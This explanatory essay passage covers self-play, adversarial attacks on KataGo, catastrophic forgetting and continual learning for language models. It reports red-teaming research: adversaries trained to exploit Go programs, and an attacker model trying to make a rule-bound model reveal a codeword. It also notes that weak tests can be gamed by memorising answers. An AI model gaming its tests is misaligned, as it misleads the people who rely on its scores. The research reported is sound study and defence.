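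AlphaZero also won while examining far fewer chess positions, about 60,000 a second to Stockfish's 60 million. During training it discovered the common human openings on its own, and in several games it gave up pieces for a long-term advantage that conventional programs would have undervalued. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game program could be both general and strong. The training method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so no single network had to learn shogi without forgetting chess.

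### What made self-play work

All three programs practised in a fast simulator that they could reset. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second, spread over 5,000 specialised processors. Losing a game had no lasting consequences, because the next one started from a fresh board. AlphaZero had no human examples, but it did have a perfect model of its world, because its search could also use the rules to work out exactly which position each possible move would produce.

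The score was also unambiguous and already agreed on, so any improvement in the score was an improvement at the game. This matters because a learner improves at whatever its score measures. Samuel, for example, fixed one part of his checkers program's formula by hand, the part that rewarded having more pieces than the opponent. He wrote that if he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to play an ever better game of "give-away" checkers.

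Self-play gives the learner an opponent that is always about as strong as it is. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game, so the results carry almost no information about which moves were better. Two equally weak players each win some games and improve together, so they don't need strong players to provide lessons at the right level.

Tesauro wrote in 1995 that a program that learns only by playing itself may explore a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that looks sound because nothing in that range exposes its flaws. He thought backgammon's dice had protected TD-Gammon by varying its games, and he noted that researchers had already found such failures in checkers and Go, which have no dice. AlphaZero's designers added random noise to its move choices in training for a similar reason. The noise widens exploration but doesn't guarantee that the program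 meets every kind of opponent.

### Mathematics and code

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies nearly the same loop to language models, with a checking program in place of the rules of the game, so nobody has to write out solutions for the model to copy. Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and two reach the right answer. Each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. In a common form of this training, each success counts as 0.75 above average and becomes more likely, while each failure counts as 0.25 below average and becomes less likely.

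If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A beginner who plays only champions has the same problem. No opponent here adjusts to the learner's level, so someone has to find problems that the model solves some of the time.

AlphaProof, the theorem prover that Silver and Sutton cite, can make such problems for itself. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes it as a language model combined with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. AlphaProof kept training while it attempted hard Mathematical Olympiad problems. It generated variants of a problem, tried to prove them, and learned from the proofs that the checker accepted. If the problem was a statement about all whole numbers, a useful variant might cover only even numbers. Proving enough variants could help it prove the original.

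AlphaProof's weights therefore changed while it worked on the task, unlike AlphaZero's during its matches. This is closer to learning on the job, though training on one problem may not make the system any better at the next. A medal in a contest for school pupils also doesn't show that AlphaProof is better than the best mathematicians. The result supports premise 2 in mathematics more strongly than premise 6.

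The method's reach depends on the quality of the check. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a model can't earn the reward with an argument that merely looks convincing. An answer key is weaker, because a model may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Software tests cover only the cases that someone wrote down. If a function should sort any list but the tests try only three lists, a program that stores those three answers passes. Training against such tests could raise a model's scores without improving its programming.

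Skills learned from checkable problems might still carry over to other work. When Silver and Sutton's essay appeared in 2025, The Decoder observed that reasoning models had become much better at mathematics but not necessarily at knowledge or creative tasks. It called generalisation perhaps the biggest challenge for reinforcement learning. The observation was about the models of that time and doesn't show that the limit is permanent.

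### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Game programs usually compete with frozen weights, so an opponent can look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by a method like AlphaZero's.

The experimenters trained an adversary, a second program meant only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned from its own moves in games against that copy, and it could consult KataGo's network to predict the replies. A new network loses almost every game to KataGo, so the experimenters started the adversary against earlier, weaker versions and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win. They were arranging by hand the evenly matched opponents that self-play provides automatically.

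Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a setting well above human strength, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. It led KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones.

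The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Wang and colleagues found that human experts could use its attack without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs consistently. None of those programs had learned from the games that people had used to develop the attack, and none could learn from losing to it.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested how much retraining, the remedy that continual learning suggests, helps KataGo resist the trick. KataGo's developer had begun starting a small share of its self-play games from positions typical of the attack, and the retrained program never lost to the original adversary. But when the researchers trained that adversary further, using 8% of the computation that the defence had taken, its win rate rose from 0% to 92% with only a slight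 change in strategy. A later variant won 56% of games against KataGo's network of May 2024, even when KataGo searched extensively. Another adversary found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds of attack and defence, training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version could still beat all the earlier adversaries, helped by training data that included games from every previous round. Yet a new adversary beat it 81% of the time at a moderate search setting, after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. Replacing KataGo's neural network with a quite different type didn't remove the weakness, so self-play itself is a likely cause, much as Tesauro's warning would suggest.

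After the repairs, KataGo could handle the attacks it had practised against, but it lost again when the size or shape of the ring changed slightly. These versions look much alike to people, and Tseng and colleagues say that it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against them. The novice learns a general rule from a short explanation, whereas KataGo failed to learn it from a great many games. A system that can keep learning is therefore still unreliable if it learns only the particular cases it meets.

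KataGo is still far better than any person in ordinary games, and finding its weakness took a determined search with access to a copy of the program. But its defeats show that a system can outperform people on average and still lose to someone who looks for its mistakes. This matters in any job with opponents. An automated auditor might catch more errors than human auditors do and still miss one kind of fraud every time, which a dishonest client could discover and exploit.

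### Outside the simulator

Games therefore establish premise 2 and the narrow form of premise 6. They show that a machine can start without human examples, learn from what it does, and go far beyond the best people at a task. TD-Gammon and AlphaZero also found good moves that experts had overlooked or rejected, which is evidence against the idea that a learner can only recombine what people already know.

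Samuel and Tesauro both saw how much this depended on the task. Samuel required an activity with a definite goal and definite, known rules, and he remarked that many economically important problems don't have such rules. He thought a learner could in principle work out the rules as well, but preferred to leave that complication for later. Tesauro's example was financial trading. A backgammon program can generate as many games as it needs, while a trading program may have only a fixed amount of historical data. If it has learned from one market crash, it can't generate more crashes to test its conclusions.

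Most office work is more like trading than backgammon in this respect, and nobody has written down all the rules for how a firm's customers will react. Better simulators could make the method usable for more of this work, but a system trained in a simulator would also learn its errors. The alternative is to learn from the work itself, where the system gets fewer attempts and its mistakes have real consequences.

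Games are also a weak test of premise 3, because their rules stay the same. *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's 2018 announcement of the final results, acknowledges that AI systems can master a skill to a very high standard but often fail when the task changes slightly.

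## Why neural networks forget, and why they can stop learning

AlphaZero used a separate network for each game, but a machine that learns on the job would have to keep its old skills in the same system that acquires new ones. Premise 3 is that it can, but ordinary neural networks do this badly. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen called this failure "catastrophic interference", and researchers now usually call it catastrophic forgetting.

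In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen explains that engineers avoided the problem, generally by training networks on data that stayed the same throughout or on a random mixture of all the tasks. Psychologists who used networks as models of the mind could not do this, because children learn one thing after another.

### One weight and two tasks

Suppose a firm uses a tiny network to predict how many days a supplier takes to deliver. The network has one weight, $w$, and its prediction is simply $w$. Supplier A takes two days and supplier B takes six, so the squared errors are

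$$L_A(w) = (w-2)^2, \qquad L_B(w) = (w-6)^2$$

The network learns A first, which sets $w$ to 2, and then trains on B alone. Each step moves the weight against the slope of B's error, $2(w-6)$. With a step size of 0.25, each step moves the weight half the remaining distance to 6.

| Steps on B | Weight $w$ | Error on B | Error on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
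| 3 | 5.5 | 0.25 | 12.25 |

The error on A rises because the update depends only on the error on B. A single weight cannot fit both suppliers, but networks also forget when they have enough weights for both tasks. Suppose the prediction for A is $w_1$ and the prediction for B is $w_1 + w_2$. Weights of (2, 4) get both right. If the network has learned A with weights of (2, 0), one step on B adds 2 to each weight, giving (4, 2). The prediction for B is now correct, but the prediction for A has risen from two days to four. B's error is zero at both (4, 2) and (2, 4), so training on B alone does not favor the setting that also works for A.

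### Three remedies and their costs

Replay stores examples from earlier tasks and mixes them into later training. In the two-weight network, training on both suppliers leads to (2, 4), the only setting with zero combined error. Lampinen connects replay with a theory of human memory in which the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the cortex learns them gradually, interleaved with other experience.

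Replay takes storage for the old data and computation to repeat it, and both grow with the number of tasks. *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) measures how much replaying different amounts of old data helps a network that predicts airflow around cars. After the network had adapted to a new task, its error on the old one was 16 to 21% lower if training had included a tenth of the old cases than if it had included none. Including half of the old cases lowered the error by 30 to 35%, and including all of them lowered it by 36 to 42%, so the first tenth gave nearly half of the benefit.

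Replay protects against forgetting only while the old examples remain in storage. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned four parking tasks in turn, practicing each for 500,000 steps. Two of the three reinforcement learning algorithms showed forgetting after the task changed. The third, which replays stored experience, remained good at perpendicular parking until its store filled at a million steps and new experience began to overwrite the old. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (2026) describes the same gradual loss in forecasting and avoids it by permanently protecting part of the store.

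Replay also works for language models. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), they forget much less if later training includes data from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. A language model can write an approximation of that text itself, so the original doesn't have to be kept. Training with very small steps also reduces forgetting, but it requires many more steps.

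Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, replaces the old examples with a penalty for moving weights that mattered to the old task:

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

Here $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ after task A, $F_i$ estimates how sensitive the network's performance on A is to that weight, and $\lambda$ controls the penalty's strength. In the one-weight example, $F$ is 2, so training minimises $(w-6)^2 + \lambda(w-2)^2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the weight settles at 4 and the error is 4 on each task. With $\lambda = 3$, it settles at 3, which reduces the error on A to 1 but raises the error on B to 9. A very large $\lambda$ would preserve A almost perfectly but leave the network almost unable to learn B.

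The penalty works much better with two weights. The prediction for A doesn't use $w_2$, so $F_2$ is zero and the penalty applies only to changes in $w_1$. Training leaves $w_1$ at 2 and raises $w_2$ to 4, which makes the predictions for both suppliers correct. Elastic weight consolidation therefore works well when the old task leaves enough weights free, but each further task leaves fewer free.

The penalty also assumes that a weighted distance between old and new weights measures how much the network has forgotten. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested such a distance on a small network and found that it accounted for only 58% of the variation in forgetting. Mitchell and colleagues point out that if a robot arm has to stay on the surface of a sphere to avoid a collision, weights close to the old, safe ones can still move it off the surface.

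Practical results have been mixed. In a sequence of robot tasks, *DRAP* (2026) found that a penalty of this kind improved retention in the short term but was not enough over the whole sequence. Replay also worked better than elastic weight consolidation in the forecasting tests, possibly because it trains the network on real examples of what it has to remember.

The third remedy gives each task its own parameters. In the two-weight example, it would freeze $w_1$ at 2 and train only $w_2$. *Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares ways of training systems to spot unusual data. Separate experts for each task had forgetting scores of zero or near zero, while a single detector trained on one task after another scored as high as 46.7. But the system grows with every task, and it needs a way to choose the right expert for each input. Completely separate experts also can't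 learn from each other.

Low-rank adaptation, a less compute-intensive method for language models, adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook. The article says this is enough for small updates but not for larger changes of skill, which would be like turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

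### When a network stops learning

Loss of plasticity can affect a network whether or not it remembers its old tasks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) give the most thorough demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They built a long series of tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, the network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. They trained it on 1,200 images, with 250 passes through the set, tested it on 200 others, and then moved on to a new pair.

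The later tasks were no harder than the early ones, so a fall in scores would mean the networks were learning less well. They scored up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did only slightly better, or even worse, than a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The size of the training steps affected when the decline began, but the decline was severe across a wide range of settings.

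In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, adding five at a time. At first, it did better than a new network trained from scratch on the same images. After about 40 kinds, its earlier training became a handicap and it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting did not cause this decline, because the network kept training on the earlier kinds.

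In the most dramatic failure, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed every attempt, although the floor and the task never changed. In reinforcement learning, changes in the agent's own behaviour are enough to change the data it learns from.

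A new network and an experienced one differ only in their weights, so Dohare and colleagues looked there for causes of the decline. They found three changes that accompanied it.

Some of the network's units had stopped responding. A common type of unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If its weights drift until the input is negative for every example, the output is always zero. Small changes to its weights then don't affect the error, so training doesn't adjust them and the unit stays dead. In a test with 800 tasks based on handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the units died. The weights had also grown larger, which can slow learning. The surviving units had become more alike, which left less variety to build on when a new task began.

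These changes explain only part of the loss. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training, made the loss of plasticity worse without worsening any of the three changes. Adam, one of the most popular methods for adjusting weights, caused a catastrophic loss of plasticity, with about 60% of units dead. Techniques that work well in a single period of training can therefore harm a network's ability to learn over a long series of them.

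Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, follows the usual training procedure but occasionally replaces a unit that contributes little. It keeps a running score for each unit,

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$$

where $h$ is the unit's current output and $w_k$ are the weights on its connections to the next layer. Suppose two units each have outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.3. If one outputs 2, its current contribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. If the other outputs 0.1, its contribution is only 0.05, so it is the likelier candidate for replacement.

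The procedure gives the chosen unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The zeros prevent the new unit from disturbing what the network already does. They also give it a score of zero, which would make it an immediate candidate for replacement, so the procedure protects it for a set number of updates while it learns something useful. Replacements are rare. In the 100-object experiment, the final layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was one in 100,000 per update, or about one unit every 200 updates.

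That was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity in the object experiment. Continual backpropagation also did best on the long series of photograph tasks, where a simple penalty on large weights kept performance improving over at least 5,000 tasks. Loss of plasticity is therefore not inherent in neural networks. But these experiments did not test whether continual backpropagation prevents forgetting, because the photograph series tested only the current pair and the object experiment kept all the old data available.

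### Scale and pretraining

Lampinen argues that both problems are much smaller in large pretrained models. A language model goes through several very different stages of training, including training on general text, training on worked examples and reinforcement learning. This would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the previous one, or left it unable to learn from the next.

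His first explanation is that a new task changes fewer of the weights in a wider network, and those changes are less likely to conflict with the ones other tasks need. In the two-weight example, this would be like B's training happening to move only $w_2$. Pretraining also helps, and he reports that it helps larger networks more. Sometimes a network only appears to forget. Its earlier layers may keep the information for an old task while it loses the final step that turns that information into an answer, so a little retraining of the last layer can recover the task. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) explores the similar idea that forgetting is at least partly a side effect of poor internal representations.

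Shenfeld and colleagues agree with part of this. They cite three earlier studies for the claim that larger models and more pretraining data make networks more robust, but they still call forgetting a persistent obstacle. Transformer is more pessimistic. It says that forgetting is as inevitable in modern language models as it was in tiny ones, and mentions some evidence that larger models may forget more. The two views can be reconciled, because forgetting can be inevitable and still be small. A larger model also starts with a higher test score, so it could lose more points than a small model and still score higher afterward.

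Pretraining does not fully prevent forgetting. *Frozen in Time* (2026) took a model pretrained on many kinds of physics and trained it further on simulations of flow around a cylinder. The model quickly and severely lost accuracy on other kinds of physics, although the size of the loss varied more than tenfold between datasets. Two measures taken beforehand, including how similarly the model represented the old and new data, accounted for 82% of this variation. When the model was later trained on real measurements, mixing in a small fraction of the cylinder simulations largely restored its accuracy on those simulations.

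Dohare and colleagues' results on plasticity support Lampinen's point about network size, but only partly support his other points. Small networks lost the most plasticity, though even those with 10,000 units per layer lost some. Lampinen says that two common techniques, layer normalisation and weight decay, can substantially reduce the loss. Weight decay is similar to the penalty on large weights that worked well in Dohare and colleagues' tests. A different form of normalisation helped at first in those tests but led to a sharper drop later, so whether normalisation works may depend on its form.

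Lampinen also mentions researchers who believe that loss of plasticity comes from sudden switches between artificial tasks, and that it may not occur if the world changes gradually. Two of Dohare and colleagues' experiments don't fit this view. In one, the ant's performance collapsed on a task that never changed. In the other, networks lost plasticity even though only one part of the input changed at a time, but these networks had just five hidden units, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

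The larger uncertainty is whether language models can keep learning over many tasks. They have done so through perhaps half a dozen stages of training, while the photograph networks declined over hundreds or thousands of tasks. Dohare and colleagues say that plasticity loss may not appear at all over a small number of tasks. They could not test language models systematically, because a single training run costs millions of dollars. A model that learned from its work every day for ten years would be updated about 3,650 times, far more than the number of training stages language models go through today.

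### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

How much a language model forgets also depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers supplied by someone else, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two methods by training a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can.

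The researchers trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare models that had become equally good at the new task. They measured the language model's older abilities with six unrelated tests. Scores on those tests hardly changed as the model improved at the new task through reinforcement learning, but fell substantially with fine-tuning. The contrast was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in those scores.

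The explanation is based on how far training moves the model from its original behaviour. Suppose the original model gives correct solution A to a question 60% of the time, a different correct solution B 10% of the time, and a wrong answer 30% of the time. If reinforcement learning rewards any correct answer, it can eliminate the wrong one and keep A and B in their original ratio of six to one, at about 86% and 14%. Fine-tuning on a textbook that always uses B would push B to 100% and A to zero. Both models would be right every time, but the model trained on the textbook would have changed much more.

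Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures the change. If $p$ gives the original probabilities and $q$ the new ones,

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

In this example, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.7)$, or about 0.36, for reinforcement learning and $\ln(1/0.1)$, or about 2.30, for fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning settles on whichever way of answering diverges least from the starting model among those that always succeed.

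They tested the explanation on a small network that had learned to recognise digits and clothes and was then trained only to tell odd digits from even ones. KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. That figure is for the divergence with $p$ and $q$ in the reverse of their order in the theorem; the theorem's order gave 93%. In the language models, the relationship was weaker, at 71%.

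Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether forgetting depends on the training method or on the answers used in training. They worked out which correct labels for the digits would change the small network least, and fine-tuned it on those. The network forgot even less than it had with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning can therefore preserve old skills too, if its examples are close to what the model would have produced itself.

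Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, in two families of language models. They too attribute the advantage to on-policy data, and suggest that data from a slightly older version of the model may be enough, which would make the benefit easier to obtain.

On scientific questions, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning left more of a model's internal circuits intact than fine-tuning did, but learned the new task more slowly. On-policy data also doesn't always prevent forgetting. PPO, which learns from its own current behaviour, was one of the two algorithms that forgot in the parking experiment. A likely reason is that parking at a new angle requires quite different actions, so even the nearest good solution is far from the old one.

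This limits what reinforcement learning contributes to premise 3. Reinforcement learning protects old skills by making small changes to what the model can already do, so it may protect them least when the new skill is most unlike them. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained moderate-sized models on one new task at a time, so their results don't show how much a model would forget after a thousand small changes in different directions.

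### Evidence from factories

The experiments so far use tasks that researchers arranged in sequence. The Bosch maintenance study by Feuerriegel, which covered 25 product configurations, is closer to ordinary work. Its continual-learning methods did better than baselines that included a separate model for each configuration. Separate models can't overwrite each other, so the continual-learning methods can't have beaten them by forgetting less. They probably did better because they applied what they learned on one configuration to others.

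A second method tested at Bosch, ReCL, avoids storing old examples by using the model itself as memory. A summary from MCML, a machine-learning centre in Munich, reports large performance gains on data from a high-volume precision-machining process and on live machine data.

These results support premise 3 in a narrow job. Twenty-five versions of related products are far more alike than accounting and contract law, which the pooled learner in Patel's argument would have to retain at the same time. Tests also tend to leave out some of the ways factories change. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for spotting defective products, shows that results depend on the order and structure of the tasks as well as on the detector, but it doesn't cover new inspection cameras or quality standards that shift over the years.

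An average score can also hide damage. *ContinualDrive* (2026) examined updates to the planning software of self-driving cars. On average, an update turned success into failure, or failure into success, in 26 to 29% of the scenarios outside the group used for that update's training. The overall success rate in those scenarios fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points, because new successes offset most of the new failures. A customer whose usual route was among the new failures would still be worse off.

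A low forgetting score can be a bad sign, because a network that learned little has little to forget. In *Uncertainty-Aware Continual Learning for 2D XRD Interpretation Using Simulated and Experimental Data* (2026), one method for classifying X-ray images forgot little but had lower overall accuracy than the methods it was compared with.

### Learning that builds on itself

Forgetting is solved when a company can keep its old data and afford to retrain on it, or can give each job its own parameters. Loss of plasticity is solved in small networks, at least over thousands of simple tasks. In large language models, pretraining, replay and on-policy data have reduced forgetting without eliminating it, and nobody has shown that these models would stay plastic through years of frequent updates. Keeping one network competent at thousands of different jobs without access to the old data remains unsolved.

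Lampinen thinks the more important gap is in cumulative learning. A system could remember everything and still learn its hundredth task as slowly as its first. In a good learner, later lessons may even improve the understanding of earlier ones. Learning a new task from examples in the context is impressive, but Lampinen says there is no universal method for carrying what a model learns there into its later work.

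Neural networks do show some cumulative learning. In the parking experiment, practicing perpendicular parking made the agents slightly better at diagonal parking before they had tried it. Dohare and colleagues' object-recognition network also benefited from its earlier training, until it lost plasticity and that training became a handicap. Continual backpropagation removed the handicap. This suggests that cumulative learning requires preserving plasticity, but plasticity is probably not enough, because a network that can still change easily may still fail to identify which earlier learning applies to a new problem.

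The difference affects how quickly a machine could overtake people. If a new job takes 10,000 attempts to learn and earlier jobs don't help, 1,000 jobs take 10 million attempts. If each job cuts the attempts needed for the next by 1%, the total is about a million. A machine that didn't learn faster with each job would have the most trouble with jobs that offer only a few chances to learn.

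## Updating a language model's weights from its own experience

A language model at work often gets only one chance at a task, because its actions, such as advising a client or placing an order, change the situation. To learn from that attempt by updating the model's weights, a system has to turn a record of what happened into training data, then train the model on it without making it worse at what it already does well. Since 2025, researchers have built several systems that do parts of this, using open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

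Most of these systems train low-rank adapters, the technique that Transformer compared to sticky notes. A language model keeps most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. Instead of adjusting a matrix $W$ directly, engineers freeze it and train two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product they add to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. In an adapter of rank 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. Engineers can keep the adapter separate, so that removing it restores the original model, or merge it permanently by adding $BA$ to $W$.

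### Writing facts into weights one at a time

A single fact is about the simplest thing a model could learn from its work. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) wrote twenty invented facts into a 4-billion-weight model from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. One fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. The researchers trained a new adapter for each fact and merged it into the model before moving on to the next.

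The study compared training on a sentence stating a fact, repeated in two formats, with training on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After training on the repeated sentence, the model could often state the fact without being able to use it. When asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, it might give Zorvathine's melting point without concluding that the vessel would melt. Marking that accepted such answers gave scores 26 to 28 points higher than strict marking. After training on varied examples, the difference was 3 to 4 points.

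After training on all twenty facts, the model trained on repetition answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly, while the model trained on varied examples answered 46% correctly. On a second set of invented facts, the models scored 2.9% and 36.8%, respectively.

How well the model remembered a fact depended mainly on how the researchers taught it later facts. They trained it on one fact and then on ten others, using either one repeated sentence or varied examples at each stage. Accuracy on the first fact was 8 to 9% when they taught the later facts by repetition and 44 to 48% when they used varied examples, whichever method they had used for the first. A later update that uses repetition can therefore undo much of an earlier one that used varied examples. Part of the loss may come from the size of the change, since training on one repeated sentence moved the weights further.

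The model trained on repetition seems to have lost access to the forgotten facts more than the facts themselves. In 54 cases, it failed every question about a fact, yet the sentence stating the fact typically kept 69% of its log-probability gain from the original training. Most of the wrong answers contained a fact that the researchers had written later. O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover the old facts.

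These results are poor for such a simple kind of learning. The original model answered 91% of questions correctly under lenient marking when the researchers put the relevant fact in its prompt instead.

### Turning records into lessons

Skills are harder to write down than facts, and a company that wants its model to learn them from use faces two further difficulties. It usually can't re-enter the user's environment to try again, and that environment returns error messages and descriptions but no score. Online Experiential Learning, a method from Microsoft Research that Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, works without a score or access to the environment:

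1. The model does its work, and the system saves a record of each attempt, including the model's actions and the text that came back.
2. The same model reads the records in turn and writes general lessons, adding them to a growing list.
3. A frozen copy of the model, called the teacher, receives the lessons in its input. The model in training, called the student, meets recorded situations without the lessons and writes its own responses. Training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.
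4. The updated model returns to work, and its new records supply the next round.

The third step is a form of distillation. At token $t$ of the student's response, let $q_t$ be the student's probabilities for the next token and $p_t$ the teacher's, which also take the lessons into account. For a response of $n$ tokens, training tries to reduce the average gap between the two:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D(q_t\,\|\,p_t)$$

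Here $D$ is the KL divergence, and training averages $L$ over many recorded situations. Suppose a player on a frozen lake can step right, into a hole, or down, onto ice. A student that hasn't learned about holes gives each move a probability of 50%. The teacher, with a lesson about holes in its input, gives the moves 5% and 95%. The divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.95)$, or about 0.83. It falls to zero when the student also gives 5% and 95%, so the student then usually avoids the hole without the lesson in its input.

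Dong and colleagues tested the method on two text games with the rules removed. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid with two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target in a six-by-six grid. The table gives the percentage of test games that the model won in the first round, with the experience in its input and then after training.

| Game and model | Experience used | In the input | After training |
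|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 4 billion weights | None | 7.5 | – |
| | Raw records | 10.9 | 7.8 |
| | Lessons | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| Frozen Lake, 1.7 billion weights | None | 7.3 | – |
| | Lessons from a larger model's games | 18.0 | 22.7 |
| | Lessons from its own games | 23.8 | 31.1 |

The model learned almost nothing from raw records, so most of the improvement came from writing lessons. The small model also learned more from its own lessons than from those of a model more than twice its size, perhaps because the larger model's advice called for play that the small one couldn't manage. On Frozen Lake, models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights all improved again in a second round. By the third round, the smallest model's responses were about 70% as long as at the start.

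Dong and colleagues used IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, to see whether this training damaged earlier abilities. The smallest model's score stayed close to its original level. When they trained it on the teacher's responses instead of its own, the score fell steadily and the model did worse at the game. This agrees with the earlier findings about on-policy data, but one test of one model can't rule out losses elsewhere.

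The gains from training required many games. In the Frozen Lake experiment in the table, lessons from 15 games raised the success rate from 7.3% to 23.8% without changing the weights. Training the weights then took 1,280 games to reach 31.1%. If the start and goal keep their usual corners, there are only 21 ways to place two holes on a three-by-three grid, so the 128 test maps must repeat one another and probably repeat training maps too.

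The method also cannot separate true lessons from false ones. Some of the Sokoban lessons that Dong and colleagues print describe the box as an obstacle and the goal as walking to the target, when the player actually has to push the box there. The model trained on these mistakes and won only 21% of games, but its score still rose, possibly because other advice in the same lessons, such as checking for walls before moving, was sound.

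### Training in the background from single attempts

Reinforcement learning for language models usually compares several attempts at the same problem, so each attempt needs its own copy of the problem. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that this requirement is one reason AI has improved more slowly at operating computers than at coding. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that tried the same checkout.

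*CLaaS*, short for "continual learning as a service" (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), presents a prototype that learns from one pass through each situation. One graphics processor runs the model for users while another trains an adapter for it. The system stores each exchange with its reward. Once it has stored 32 examples, the trainer repeatedly draws random batches, updates the adapter and loads the new version into the working model. Each update takes 5 to 10 seconds and runs while the model handles requests, so users don't have to wait for it.

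CLaaS gets more out of scarce experience by using each record many times, but the model changes while a record sits in the store. The training objective therefore weights a reply $y$ by how much its probability has changed:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the model originally gave a successful reply with a probability of 20% and would now give it with a probability of 30%, the ratio $\rho$ is 1.5. Two of the three algorithms that Fallah and colleagues tested cap this ratio at 1.2 for a success, so beyond that point the old record no longer raises the reply's probability.

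The third algorithm, self-distillation, resembles the Microsoft method. A slowly changing copy of the model receives the feedback on an attempt and produces probabilities for a better reply. Training then moves the working model's probabilities towards those of the copy. This provides a signal for each token instead of the single number that a reward gives for a whole reply.

In the test, a model with 8 billion weights had to follow a set of rules, such as never revealing a codeword, while another model tried to make it break them. The attacker could send up to three messages per scenario and adapted to what had worked before. A program judged each reply. The model went through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and after each group Fallah and colleagues tested it on all five. The in-context version kept its weights fixed, and its input included up to 20,000 tokens of feedback from earlier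 scenarios. The table shows percentages of successful defences, except for forgetting, which is a loss in percentage points.

| Method | Groups not yet met | Forgetting | All groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 27.2 |
| In-context learning | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| Self-distillation | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

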